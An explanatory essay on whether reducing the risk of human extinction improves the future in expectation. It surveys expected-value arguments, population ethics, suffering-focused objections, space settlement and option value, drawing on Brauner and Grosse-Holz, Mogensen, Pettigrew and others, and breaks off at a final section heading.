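# Is the long-term future good in expectation? Whether reducing the risk of human extinction makes the future better

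## What the question asks and what an answer depends on

Human extinction is the death of all humans, leaving no descendants. Extinction risk reduction is any effort that makes it less likely, such as developing vaccines against engineered pathogens or lowering the odds of nuclear war. Some reasons to reduce the risk concern people alive now, but since the late 1970s philosophers have focused most on a reason that concerns people who do not yet exist. Earth-originating life might last for millions of years and include vastly more beings than live today. If those beings matter as much as present people, a catastrophe that prevents all their lives looks far worse than one that kills billions but lets the species recover.

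The size of the future determines how much is at stake, but not whether the future is good or bad. In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018) start from the worry that future people might have terrible lives they cannot escape, or that humane values might have little influence and future agents might do great harm to others. They conclude that reducing extinction risk has positive expected value, but they treat this as a claim that needs an argument.

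### The basic formula

The argument runs on expected value: multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, then add up the results. Lowering the probability of extinction moves some probability from the futures without humanity to the futures with it, so

**benefit = fall in the probability of extinction × (expected value of the future if humanity survives − expected value if it does not)**

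The first factor is positive for any effort that works, so the answer depends on whether the bracket is above or below zero.

The expected value of humanity's survival can be negative even if good futures are more likely than bad ones, and positive even if bad futures are more likely. Suppose for now that a future without humanity is worth zero. In one invented case, survival brings a 60% chance of a future worth +10 and a 40% chance of one worth −20, so its expected value is 6 − 8 = −2. Although things will probably go well, an effort that cuts extinction risk by one percentage point does harm, because it changes expected value by −0.02. In a second invented case, survival brings a 30% chance of +100 and a 70% chance of −10, so its expected value is 30 − 7 = +23. The same effort is then worth +0.23, although things will probably go badly. Multiplying every outcome's value by a trillion changes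 neither sign. An optimist therefore has to defend a view about how good the best futures would be and how bad the worst would be, as well as how likely they are.

The value of a future without humanity matters too, and it may not be zero. Roger Crisp's *Pessimism about the Future* describes a hypothetical asteroid that destroys all sentient life and makes it impossible for such life to evolve again. Zero is a reasonable value in that case. But an engineered pandemic would probably spare most other animals, because pathogens do not easily cross between distantly related species, and those animals would go on living and suffering. If the future without humanity were worth −5, humanity's survival in the first invented case would make the future better instead of worse: −2 − (−5) = +3.

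### Parfit's question and what a judgement requires

The philosopher Derek Parfit asked a related question, whether human history as a whole will have been worth it. In *On what matters*, Parfit (2011) was inclined to think that the past had been worth it, since the parts he knew about had contained more happiness than suffering. He leaned the same way about the future, writing that our descendants "might, I believe, make the future very good". His discussion is brief, and Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, points out that "might" is much weaker than "will". In his last volume, Parfit (2017) wrote that people will increasingly have the power to make life good, which also leaves open whether they will do so.

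Simon Knutsson discusses the opposite idea about the past, that history up to now has been worse than an empty world. Deciding whether to prevent extinction doesn't require settling that dispute. The past is the same whether or not humanity survives, so it doesn't affect the difference in value between the two outcomes. If history so far were worth −50 and the future +23, there would still be good reason to prevent extinction, because survival would raise the total from −50 to −27.

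Mogensen therefore compares possible worlds that share the actual past and differ in whether humanity dies out by some date. He suggests that a near date makes sense because people today have more control over survival in this century than in distant ones. A near date also postpones the question of who counts as human. If *Homo sapiens* disappeared but billions of minds copied from human brains lived on in computers, many people would hesitate to call that extinction. The worlds differ in whether humans survive, but the total for each includes the welfare of every being that matters morally, including animals and possible digital minds.

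How bad extinction would be depends on which world with survivors we compare it to. Mogensen draws an analogy with the ethics of death. When a bus kills a young pedestrian, we measure the loss against the life she would have had with no collision, not against a life in which the bus maimed her and she died a few weeks later. Similarly, we should measure the loss from extinction against a world in which the threat never struck. That seems right as a measure of how bad extinction would be, but less obviously right as a guide to policy. Some efforts work by turning a fatal catastrophe into a barely survivable one, and the civilisation that survives may have worse prospects than one that was never hit.

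Finally, the answer depends on how we value gambles. Expected value is the simplest method, but Mogensen does not assume it is correct. A risk-averse person could accept every number in the second invented case and still refuse the gamble because of its 70% chance of −10.

### Extinction and existential catastrophe

Writers on this subject often speak of existential risk, which is broader than extinction risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it to include the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life and the permanent, drastic destruction of its potential for desirable development. A dystopia that no one can ever overthrow falls under the second part even if trillions of people live in it. The philosopher Toby Ord similarly means a catastrophe that destroys humanity's long-term potential. On his estimates, even a full-scale nuclear war would probably not qualify. Shulman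 and Thornley report in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that Ord puts the chance of such a war over the next hundred years at about 5%, but the existential risk from nuclear war at only about 1 in 1,000, because humanity would very probably recover.

Preventing a permanent dystopia is good almost by definition, but preventing extinction is good only if the bracketed term in the formula is positive. That term includes dystopias, because humanity survives in them. In the first invented case, moving ten percentage points of probability from the −20 future to the +10 future raises the value of survival from −2 to +1 without changing the risk of extinction. *Better Futures* (2025), a series of essays from the research organisation Forethought, discusses improvements of this kind.

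### How the ethical view changes the answer

The values in the formula come from an ethical theory, and two people who agree on every prediction can still disagree about the sign.

On the total view, the value of a population is the sum of the welfare in it, so adding a happy life makes the world better and adding a miserable one makes it worse. This is the view that most naturally makes extinction a colossal loss. Brauner and Grosse-Holz assume it for much of their argument, though they think the reasoning carries over to similar views. The total view also implies that for any population of excellent lives there is a better one made up of many more lives barely worth living, which Parfit named the repugnant conclusion. Mogensen notices that this implication can count against humanity, because if wild animals have lives just above the neutral point and humans displace enough of them, the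 total view may favour the animals.

Suffering-focused views give preventing suffering priority over creating happiness, to varying degrees. The total view values a future with 100 units of happiness and 10 of suffering at +90. A view that gives suffering twenty times the weight of happiness values it at −100. Negative utilitarianism, which counts only suffering, values it at −10, and adding happiness would not change that. On threshold views, some suffering is so extreme that no amount of happiness can make up for it. Negative utilitarianism favours the end of everything that can suffer, of which humans are a small part, so even this view does not directly recommend human extinction.

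A third position, the procreation asymmetry, seems at first to lead to the same place. On this view, adding a bad life makes the world worse, while adding a good one makes it neither better nor worse. Any long future will contain some wretched lives; if the happy ones count for nothing, surely extinction wins? Mogensen argues that it does not, with a case along these lines:

| | Afryea | Beom-seok | Csaba |
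|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | 5 | never exists | never exists |
| World 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| World 3 | 5 | −1 | 5 |

World 3 is plausibly better than World 2, since Csaba gains more than Beom-seok loses. According to the asymmetry, World 1 is not better than World 2, which merely adds two lives worth living. World 1 therefore cannot be better than World 3, because it would then also be better than World 2. So adding a bad life together with a good one need not make things worse. But this neutrality about adding lives worth living can also cancel out good things, which is a problem for those who favor humanity's survival. On the asymmetry, extinction may be neither better nor worse than survival.

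To choose among these views, Brauner and Grosse-Holz appeal to a person's reflected preferences, meaning what that person would want after ideal reflection with full information. Depending on the person, this might involve keeping present moral intuitions and learning more facts about consciousness, or it might involve millions of years of philosophical discussion. The standard is sensible, but nobody has met it, so some uncertainty about the right values remains in any estimate of the sign. In an interview recorded in December 2025 with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Mogensen said he still suspected that extinction would be very bad, but thought that the arguments on the other side should leave people somewhat less certain of it.

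### Why space settlement carries most of the weight

Most people who try to estimate the value of the future concentrate on space settlement, the spread of Earth-originating civilisation beyond Earth in biological or digital form. The reachable universe seems to have room for enormously more beings than one planet, and Brauner and Grosse-Holz judge that a surviving humanity is not too unlikely to settle it. If the chance of settlement were only 1%, and a settled future held a million times as many beings as an earthbound one, settled futures would still contribute about 10,000 times as much to the expected population as earthbound ones. If value and disvalue grow with the number of beings, as they do on the total view, nearly all of both lies in settled futures. Brauner and Grosse-Holz therefore take "a future with humanity" to mean one with space settlement.

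This simplifies the problem because the next few thousand years on Earth hardly affect the sum, but it also makes the problem harder because the sum now depends on the conduct of civilisations about which there is almost no evidence. The huge population is not certain either. Alexandrie and Eden (2025) examine the argument with population models and find that it relies on particular assumptions about how the world's population will develop. And on a view that ranks worlds by average welfare, the number of people would not have this effect.

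### Reasons that do not wait for an answer

Extinction would kill everyone now alive, which is a reason to prevent it whatever the distant future holds. In *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, Gregory Lewis (2018) estimated the value of preventing extinction for this reason alone, giving no weight to the happiness of people who would otherwise never exist. He assumed a world of 7.6 billion people with an average of 32.5 years left to live, so sudden extinction would take away 247 billion years of life. He also assumed that the risk of extinction was 1% over the century, or 0.01% a year, and that spending a billion dollars in a year would cut that year's risk by one hundredth, from 0.01% to 0.0099%. On these assumptions, the billion dollars would save about 247,000 years of life in expectation, at roughly $4,000 per year of life. When Lewis used ranges instead of single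 figures, he got a mean of $9,200 per year of life and a spread from $1,500 to $26,000.

That is worse value than the best global health charities offer, but better than rich countries get from extra healthcare spending. The inputs are guesses, and the risk estimate matters most. If the risk were 10% a century and the same spending reduced it by the same proportion, the mean would drop to about $900.

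Others put the risk much higher. Shulman and Thornley combine Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war into at least a 17% chance of a catastrophe that kills five billion or more people in the next hundred years. They calculate that this gives an American alive today about a 1% risk of dying in such a catastrophe within a decade, about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident. They conclude that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies far more government spending on prevention, even if future generations do not matter at all. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) also finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year to reduce this risk is justified in most of the scenarios he models, even with no value placed on future generations.

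These calculations assume that present people's lives are worth prolonging, which few dispute. But they do not show that preventing extinction is good all things considered. Anyone who accepts the total view and expects a vast, miserable future will conclude that its misery outweighs the benefit of saving eight billion lives.

The other independent reason is that humanity may be valuable in itself, apart from how well individual lives go. The philosopher Johann Frick compares it to a great work of art or a natural wonder, whose value calls for preserving it. Samuel Scheffler likewise thinks there is reason to extend the chain of generations, and Patrick Kaczmarek and Simon Beard argue that we have an obligation to past people, who made sacrifices for a future that extinction would prevent. Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, replies with a continuum of futures that starts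 with every life barely worth living and changes one life at a time until every life is barely not worth living. If humanity has extra value, then at some point on the continuum that value should make survival better than extinction even though the lives contain more bad than good. Fanciullo finds this implausible and thinks any rule that blocks it is arbitrary. A defender could accept the result when the bad only slightly outweighs the good, since a second source of value is bound to decide some close cases.

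The appeal to humanity's own value can support survival when the balance of welfare is close, but it is a poor defence against a really terrible future. Frick himself grants that the reason to preserve humanity gives way if future lives would be very bad. Mogensen argues that only something valuable on the whole deserves preserving, and that if human survival would bring so much suffering that the total view recommended extinction, that would be strong evidence that humanity is not valuable on the whole. How likely such a future is, and how much good the alternatives would hold, are questions for the long-term argument, and the dispute over the sign concerns only that argument.

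## Whether a surviving civilisation would create more good than bad

Brauner and Grosse-Holz estimate the value of space settlement by projecting the welfare of today's humans and animals into space, and separately by considering what future agents will want and be able to do. For both, they assume that a universe without humanity is worth zero. They count any settlement that begins with human civilisation, even by an artificial intelligence that humans built and lost control of, so their average includes futures in which human values have no influence.

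### Projecting today's world into space

If humanity spread to other planets much as it is now, taking its farms and wildlife along, the people would probably have good lives. In nearly every country more than half the population reports being happy, Americans questioned at random moments rate their happiness at 65 out of 100 on average, and suicide causes only 1.7% of deaths in the US. This is moderate evidence at best, because people value their lives for reasons other than how they feel, and someone with a miserable life may carry on for the sake of a family or out of fear of death.

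Farmed animals would probably have bad lives if farming stayed as it is, since 93% of them live on factory farms. The lives of wild animals are harder to judge, and there are far more of them. For every human there are about 10,000 wild vertebrates and between 100 million and 10 billion insects and spiders. Most small species produce huge numbers of young that die soon after birth, often painfully. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect animals to become less numerous relative to humans, because wild populations have been shrinking and meat substitutes may replace animal farming. However, meat consumption per person has risen for more than fifty years.

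To add all these lives together, we need to decide how much a beetle's welfare counts compared with a person's. One rough guide to how much an animal can experience is its number of neurons. In Brauner and Grosse-Holz's model, settlement has positive expected value if each being's welfare is weighted by its number of neurons, but negative if it is weighted by the square root of that number.

Suppose, for example, that one human has a welfare of +1, that 10,000 insects each have a welfare of −1 before weighting, and that an insect has a millionth as many neurons as a human.

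| Weighting | Weight of one insect | All 10,000 insects | Total with the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron count | 0.000001 | −0.01 | +0.99 |
| Square root of neuron count | 0.001 | −10 | −9 |

Using the square root of the neuron count makes each insect count a thousand times as much, and we don't know enough about consciousness to say which weighting is right. With 100 million insects per human, the low end of today's range, the total in the example is −99 even under the plain neuron count, so a positive total also requires settlers to take far fewer insects per person than Earth has now. Brauner and Grosse-Holz have low confidence in their figures for this ratio, for the welfare of humans and insects, and for the chance that humanity will eventually improve the lives of wild animals. Changing any of these could flip the sign of the total, and they conclude that the sign is unclear from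 the projection.

### Whether past progress is a good guide

Over the last two centuries, billions of people have escaped poverty and early death. An optimist might put more weight on this trend than on how things are now, and expect it to continue. In *The Darwinian Honeymoon*, Schmied (2026) uses the history of the chicken to argue that the trend is weaker evidence than it looks.

The chicken's wild ancestor, the red junglefowl, perhaps numbered in the tens of millions. By 1700 there were about a billion domestic chickens, which ranged freely by day, slept in coops safe from predators, ate food that humans gave them and usually had quick deaths. Someone extrapolating from this trend would have predicted a very good future for chickens. Then antibiotics, vaccines and vitamin D supplements made it possible to keep birds indoors at extreme densities, and breeders produced chickens that grow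 too fast for their own hearts and legs. Schmied took these facts from a language model and calls the population numbers very uncertain, but the argument depends only on the direction of change.

His explanation is that competition favours whatever grows and spreads. Early on, the easiest way to grow is to enlist existing agents and give them what they want. Later, another arrangement grows faster without them. In a follow-up, *Clarifying the Darwinian Honeymoon*, Schmied describes this as a case of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking a goal once something optimises hard for the measure. Any process powerful enough to displace humans would first have to make them richer, so we would see progress whether or not displacement followed.

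Schmied's claim is about how much we should learn from past progress, not a prediction that humans will share the chickens' fate. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose you start out thinking that a good long-term future and a bad one are equally likely, and that two centuries of progress were certain in any history that ends well. Observing that progress should raise your probability of a good future from 50% to 77% if it had a 30% chance of happening in a history that ends badly, but only to 53% if it had a 90% chance.

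Readers of *The Darwinian Honeymoon* objected that chickens never had control over their situation, whereas humans can foresee a problem and coordinate to solve it. Schmied accepts that humans are far more powerful than chickens, but doubts that power reliably improves welfare. Farming made humans more powerful, yet experts tend to think it lowered their welfare at first. Still, the objection suggests a better kind of evidence than the trend itself. If life improved because people used better tools to get what they wanted, we should ask what future people will want.

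### What future agents will want

In their second estimate, Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect future agents to have much more powerful tools than we do, and so to be able to create enormous value or disvalue. Much then depends on these agents' other-regarding preferences, which are preferences about the world that do not depend on how it affects the agent who holds them. Examples are a parent's wish for their children to be happy, even if the parent will never hear about it, and a soldier's wish for the enemy to suffer, even when it brings no advantage.

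Natural selection might eliminate these preferences. The desire to help others for its own sake may have evolved because our ancestors could not calculate when helping would benefit them, and agents who can calculate this need that desire less. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, replies that selection among far-sighted agents favours patience, not selfishness. An altruist who cares about the distant future also has reason to gather resources and survive. Carl Shulman adds that altruists settling space would be at only a very slight disadvantage against rivals who care only about expansion.

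But patient agents are not necessarily kind. A machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible would be extremely patient, and a dictator who expected to live for a million years might be too. Selection may also favour agents who want to spread life whatever its quality over agents who would settle a planet only if the lives there would be good. A single world authority could end the competition, but the future would then depend on that authority's values. The essayist Brian Tomasik is also sceptical, because he thinks humane values have only mild control over the world today and would be surprised if they had much more in the far future.

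Brauner and Grosse-Holz consider the case where other-regarding preferences survive, and compare them with the preferences we would have after reflection. Future agents may want the same things as we would (parallel preferences), things to which we would be indifferent (orthogonal preferences), or exactly what we would want to prevent (opposed preferences). If future agents care about moral reflection, they will have more time, knowledge and intelligence for it than we do, which makes some agreement likely. If they do not, their values could drift almost anywhere, but very few possible values are the exact opposite of ours. For example, a machine built only to make paperclips would not try to prevent happy lives for their own sake.

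The way people behave today gives some support to the view that a surviving civilisation would create more good than bad. Some people are cruel or hateful, but most would prefer others to be happy if they didn't have to give anything up for it. Societies pass laws against hurting people and hardly ever against helping them, so if 5% of a population wanted to torment some group and the other 95% objected, fewer than 5% would probably end up doing it.

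Orthogonal preferences can still lead to terrible results. Slave owners wanted wealth and meat eaters want meat, and both groups have been largely indifferent to the suffering that slaves and animals endure as a side effect. Brauner and Grosse-Holz therefore distinguish between powerful agents and powerless beings. They expect the powerful to do well, since a civilisation that has avoided extinction and settled space must be fairly good at cooperating. The powerless could be far more numerous, and might include animals, robots that can feel, or minds simulated for research or entertainment.

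Nobody knows how such minds would feel by default. In animals, evolution may have made pain more intense than pleasure, because an animal loses more offspring from one deadly injury than it can gain from any single meal. Designed minds need not inherit this imbalance. Anthis (2022), in *The Future Might Not Be So Great*, also asks whether the beings who can suffer will be able to protect themselves. Designers may have no reason to give working minds the capacity to suffer, or most of the minds that can suffer may be small, strange and completely under someone else's control.

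### Why a few good futures might outweigh many bad ones

The optimistic conclusion depends on the difference between deliberate effects and side effects. Minds built to do a job will feel good or bad only as a side effect, while minds built to be as happy or as miserable as possible could contain far more welfare or suffering for the same resources. The human body suggests how much more, since the brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, only part of that supports conscious experience, and only a small part of conscious experience is especially intense.

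If altruists are more common than sadists, more resources will go into deliberately creating happiness than into deliberately creating misery. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think that the rather good futures contain more net value than the rather bad ones contain net disvalue, so their argument does not require most futures to be good. They expect this difference because agents in the bad futures mostly pursue things that do not matter and cause harm only as a side effect.

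The table below tests this with invented figures for a civilisation that has 100 units of resources. It spends 5 on minds made to be happy, 1 on minds made to suffer, and 94 on other things. In the first row, each unit spent on happy minds produces +100, each unit spent on suffering minds produces −100, and each unit spent on other things produces −1 as a side effect.

| Assumption | Deliberate happiness | Deliberate suffering | Side effects | Total |
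|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | +500 | −100 | −94 | +306 |
| Side effects five times as bad | +500 | −100 | −470 | −70 |
| Happiness worth a tenth as much | +50 | −100 | −94 | −144 |
| Deliberate suffering counts five times as much | +500 | −500 | −94 | −94 |

With the starting figures, a small share of altruistic spending easily outweighs the harm from everything else. But each change in the other rows makes the total negative, and there is a serious argument for each.

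Factory farming is a reason to expect worse side effects. Someone in 1921 who predicted that moral progress would soon reduce the suffering humans cause would have been badly wrong, because industrial farming was about to expand enormously. Digital minds may be even harder to sympathise with than chickens. Brauner and Grosse-Holz hope that a little concern for working digital minds would be enough to prevent most of their suffering, since this should be possible while keeping most of their productivity. That is plausible if treating them well costs little. But most people today say they care about farm animals, and the extra cost of treating them well has been enough to keep factory farms in business. Anthis points out that this history is encouraging because people do not want animals to suffer, but discouraging because they have had the power to stop it and have not used it.

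The third row reflects the idea that value is complex and suffering is simple. The philosopher Thomas Hurka describes one world containing only intense, mindless pleasure and another containing only intense physical pain. To many people the first seems good but not very good, while the second seems vastly worse than nothing. If a really good life also needs friendship, knowledge, freedom, contact with reality and the like, all at once, then it is much harder to produce than a really bad one, which needs only pain. Many people who hold this view would refuse to enter Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that gives its user any experience they like, so they can't count a galaxy of blissful simulations as a great success.

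This objection does not apply to people who think happiness is all that makes a life good, because on that view happiness is as simple as suffering. It is weaker for people who think simple pleasures, though far from the best things in life, can cancel out simple pains. For everyone else, it undermines the assumption that altruists could produce good as efficiently as sadists could produce harm.

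The last row represents a suffering-focused view. Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept that settlement may have negative expected value on relatively strong versions of this view. They judge it positive on a majority, "but not overwhelming majority", of welfarist views.

Agents who aren't sadists might also cause suffering deliberately. An agent might threaten to torture simulated people to extort resources from someone who cares about them. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect such threats to use few resources because the threats are bad for everyone. Anthis notes that a threat may work without being carried out, but that threats become more dangerous if suffering minds are easy to create.

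### How confident anyone should be

Anthis tried to weigh the debate systematically. He lists six arguments that the expansion of humanity would be good, including historical progress and cooperation, six that it would be bad, including historical harms and threats, and eleven that could point either way. He and other people scored the strength of each argument, and he combined the scores using different methods. The total was highly negative about 30% of the time, weakly negative 40% and weakly positive 30%. It was almost never highly positive, and he concludes that the expected value is not highly positive.

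These percentages show how often different ways of combining the scores gave each result, not how likely good and bad futures are. Anthis warns that many of the arguments overlap, so it is easy to count the same evidence twice. Adding up scores also poorly captures the claim that a few excellent futures contain most of the value, because an argument can be weak evidence about what is likely and still concern an enormous outcome. The exercise still shows that someone who takes a wide range of arguments seriously can easily end up with an estimate near zero.

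Five people with little background in the subject reached more favourable verdicts in 2022, even though they had taken on the task of arguing against Brauner and Grosse-Holz. Afterwards, each gave their own probability that reducing extinction risk has positive expected value. One said 50%, another 55% assuming happiness and suffering count equally, and another 85%. A fourth said 95% for extinction risks from AI and 75% for the rest. The fifth gave only 30% for pressing a button that lowers the risk of extinction and changes nothing else, but 75% for actual efforts, mainly because work on AI alignment should also prevent some terrible futures.

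All these numbers depend on intuition, and Buhler (2025), in *Optimistic Longtermism and Suspicious Judgment Calls*, asks whether we should trust it. Two experts who know every argument could still disagree about the sign because they weigh the arguments differently, and no further argument shows whose weighing is correct. Buhler suggests that evolution may have inclined us towards beliefs that favour having children and expanding the population, whether or not those beliefs are true. He had said earlier, in *An Evolutionary Argument undermining Longtermist thinking?*, that there was no evolutionary pressure against misjudging the far future. If we have no reason to trust the optimist's judgement, it may be right to have no view at all, and Buhler does not take his argument as support for pessimism.

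Commenters on Buhler's essay objected that it is easy to invent an evolutionary story for almost any belief, and that this one lacks evidence. If evolution had given us a strong bias towards creating more people, we would not expect so many people to feel that adding happy people is morally neutral. They also objected that if relying on judgement calls made a belief unjustified, we could not even justify believing in the external world. Buhler answers that he is only asking whether these particular judgements are reliable. That is a fair question, because we can check our judgement about ordinary matters against what happens next, but nobody has received feedback on a guess about how digital minds will feel in a million years.

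### Leaving the decision to our descendants

Uncertainty about whether the future would be good or bad overall might seem to be a reason to prevent extinction. If humanity survives, wiser descendants can work out whether settling space would be good and refrain if it would not, whereas extinction permanently removes that choice. Nick Bostrom has made an argument of this kind, and the philosopher William MacAskill wrote in 2014 that if we continue to exist, "we always have the option of letting ourselves go extinct".

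Brauner and Grosse-Holz agree that this option has some value, but think it is small. Our descendants would have to understand the consequences of settlement better than we do, care about the right things, and be willing to give up the economic benefits. They would also have to coordinate well enough to keep any group from settling space on its own. Agents who met these conditions would probably settle space fairly humanely if they did go. Indifferent or malicious agents would do most of the damage, and they would not stop for moral reasons.

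Brauner and Grosse-Holz illustrate this with made-up values for space settlement. We do not know whether indifferent or good agents will control the future, nor do we know whether we would hold a suffering-focused or a balanced view after ideal reflection.

| Our view after reflection | Indifferent agents | Good agents, no option | Good agents, with option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffering-focused | −100 | −10 | 0 |
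| Balanced | −5 | +100 | +100 |

If each combination of agents and views has a probability of 25%, the expected value without the option to call off settlement is (−100 − 10 − 5 + 100) / 4 = −3.75. Good agents share our reflected view, so they will call off settlement if that view is suffering-focused, which changes the −10 to 0 and raises the average to −1.25. The −100 remains because indifferent agents have no interest in preventing it. If they also stopped whenever settlement was bad, the average would be +25. The actual option therefore adds 2.5 to the expected value, less than a tenth of the 28.75 that a perfect one would add.

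*Extinction risk reduction has little option value*, an excerpt from a master's thesis, reaches the same conclusion without numbers. The option to change course later has value only if a future civilisation is both able and willing to do so when the future looks bad, but such a civilisation would seldom face a bad future. There are exceptions, such as a small altruistic group that could end a terrible civilisation but not reform it. However, the same power could let a small group destroy a civilisation with an excellent future.

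Anthis goes further and calls the option-value argument circular because it assumes that humanity will use its options well. That assumption is mostly what people dispute when they doubt that preventing extinction is good. He adds that humanity may be unable to turn back once self-replicating probes are on their way to other stars.

The option is worth more to people who are uncertain mainly about ethics and who trust future agents to be altruistic and reflect carefully. It is worth nothing to someone whose main worry is that future agents won't be altruistic at all. Brauner and Grosse-Holz used a model in which the 90% confidence interval for the value of the future ran from −0.9 to 0.9, and estimated the option's value at 0.07. Adding that could turn an estimate of −0.05 into +0.02, but it would make little difference to someone who started at −0.5.

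## Suffering-focused objections and the replies to them

Brauner and Grosse-Holz's optimism depends on the view that enough happiness can make up for any amount of suffering. Someone who rejects that view can accept all their predictions, including that future agents will create far more happiness than misery, and still conclude that settling space would be bad.

### Whether happiness can make up for agony

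The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius pointed out that the total view implies what he called the Very Repugnant Conclusion: for any world of people with wonderful lives and no suffering, there is a better world in which an even larger number of people live in unrelieved agony and everyone else has a life barely worth living. For example, a billion people with a welfare of +100 have a total welfare of 100 billion. A world with 10 billion people at −100 and 2 trillion people at +1 has a total of −1 trillion plus 2 trillion, or 1 trillion, which is ten times as much.

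A suffering-focused critic of Brauner and Grosse-Holz rules this out with the Perfection Dominance Principle, under which a world where every life is as good as we care to imagine and nobody suffers is no worse than a world where any number of beings experience only terrible suffering, regardless of who else lives there. Giving suffering a fixed extra weight does not satisfy the principle. If suffering counts twenty times as much as happiness, the ten billion people in agony contribute −20 trillion, and 21 trillion lives at +1 make the second world better again.

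The critic therefore defends a threshold view called lexical priority for extreme suffering. On this view, we compare futures first by how much extreme suffering they contain, and consider happiness only if they contain the same amount. Suppose a settled future holds a million billion lives, and one in a million, or a billion in total, consists mostly of agony. This future may be extremely good on the total view, but on a lexical view it is worse than an empty universe.

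The Perfection Dominance Principle does not by itself settle whether extinction would be better than survival, because it compares a perfect world with one that contains agony, whereas extinction leaves a world with no people. Someone could accept the principle by holding that the value of happiness has an upper limit and the badness of suffering does not. They could then welcome a mostly happy Earth but might still oppose settling space, because more agony would keep making things worse after more happiness had stopped adding value.

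The stronger conclusion requires something like the conviction behind Ivan Karamazov's question in Dostoyevsky's novel about whether you would build a world of peace and happiness if you had to torture one child to do it. Many people would refuse, but they may be refusing to torture a child as a means to an end rather than judging that the resulting world would be worse than nothing.

### Objections to lexical priority

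Defenders of the total view often blame these intuitions on scope neglect, which means that our feelings don't grow in proportion to the numbers involved. A trillion happy lives hardly feel better than a billion, so we underestimate how much suffering they could make up for. The critic replies that the opposite intuitions are suspect too, because evolution favours creatures that think life is worth its pain. And when people accept suffering for the sake of something good, the good thing often prevents or relieves other suffering, so their choice doesn't show that happiness by itself compensates for suffering. The critic grants that suffering-focused intuitions have their own biases. For instance, people so far have suffered more intensely than they have been happy, and future technology could change that.

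Small probabilities cause more trouble for the lexical view. Combined with expected value, it implies choosing a mediocre world with no risk of extreme agony over a near-utopia with a one-in-a-trillion chance of a single episode of it. The critic answers that the total view has the same problem in reverse, since it implies accepting almost certain agony for billions in return for a one-in-a-trillion chance of sufficiently enormous bliss. That is true, but the total view has this absurd implication only when the possible bliss is fantastically large. Under the lexical view, any difference in the chance of extreme agony decides even ordinary choices.

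Lexical views also need a sharp line between some pains and others. Pains can be arranged in a row from torture to a pinprick, each very slightly milder than the last. If many instances of a slightly milder pain are always worse than a few of the harsher one, then enough pinpricks are worse than torture. To avoid this, a lexical view must say that somewhere in the row, a single instance of one pain is worse than any number of instances of the next, slightly milder one. The suffering-focused critic replies that similar step-by-step reasoning can lead us into absurd gambles, in which we repeatedly accept a slightly smaller chance of winning in exchange for a vastly bigger prize, until almost no chance is left.

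Arrhenius also proved that no theory of population ethics can satisfy five particular principles at once, though each seems very hard to deny. The total view rejects the principle that rules out the Very Repugnant Conclusion. The critic rejects another, which says roughly that turning enough barely good lives into wonderful ones can justify one slightly bad life. The proof assumes that a finite number of small steps leads from a very good life to a very bad one. Some lexical views avoid the proof by denying this, but that brings back the sharp line. Each side has to accept something that looks false, and the critic concludes that neither should be confident.

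### A compromise weight

Some plausible moral views give suffering more weight than happiness, and others weight them equally, but hardly any give suffering less weight. Anyone who takes all of these views seriously should therefore give suffering more weight than happiness. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, puts the weight of suffering at about 4 to 10 times that of happiness, an estimate from draft work. A future with 100 units of happiness and 10 of suffering would be worth 60 at a weight of 4 and zero at a weight of 10.

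MacAskill expects future agents to miss opportunities to create good things more often than they create bad things. He also thinks astronomical suffering is hard to prevent. He suspects, though he is far from certain, that making good futures better should generally take priority over preventing the worst ones.

Lexical views treat extreme suffering as infinitely more important than happiness, so in a simple average of moral views weighted by credence, even a 1% credence in a lexical view would outweigh everything else. Giving such views only finite weight therefore requires limiting their influence somehow.

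### Risk aversion without a special view of suffering

Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, reaches a pessimistic result while counting happiness and suffering equally. He changes how we choose between gambles. His model has four possible futures and measures value in years of extremely happy human life.

| Future | Value | Probability |
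|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Long and mediocre, or shorter and happy | 10¹¹ | about 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

The long happy future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one, so preventing extinction has positive expected value. Lowering the risk by 1 in 100,000 adds about a billion happy years in expectation.

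Pettigrew then uses a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak that lets a cautious person give more weight to worse outcomes. The person replaces the probability *x* of doing at least as well as some outcome with a function of it, such as *x*^1.5. The weight of the long happy future falls from 1 in 100,000 to 0.00001^1.5, or about 3 in 100 million. The weight of the long miserable future rises from 10 in 100 million to 1 − 0.9999999^1.5, or about 15 in 100 million. The miserable future then has almost five times the weight of the happy one, so a higher risk of extinction is an improvement under this theory.

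This is only moderate caution. Someone this cautious would value a 50% chance of 100 units about as much as 35 units for certain. The result holds whatever the initial probability of extinction, but it depends on how good the best future is. If art, knowledge and other achievements made the long happy future three times as valuable, preventing extinction would again be the better choice. Pettigrew does not recommend hastening extinction. He expects many readers to reject the ethical assumptions that lead to that conclusion, and remains agnostic himself.

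He also argues that people who enjoy risk should be cautious when their choices could harm others. If five of eight roped climbers would risk a dangerous ascent and three would not, he thinks the leader should turn back. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, reply that a duty not to expose people to serious harm without their consent explains this case better. They add that our choices affect who will exist and how those people feel about risk, so there is no fixed set of future attitudes to respect.

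Their other objection applies even if we should be very cautious. If we can cut the probability of a long miserable future by a fixed amount, moving that probability to a good future is better than moving it to extinction, whatever our attitude to risk. Pettigrew's argument therefore gives a cautious person a reason to work directly against the causes of a miserable future, such as permanent totalitarianism.

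### Who would settle space instead of us

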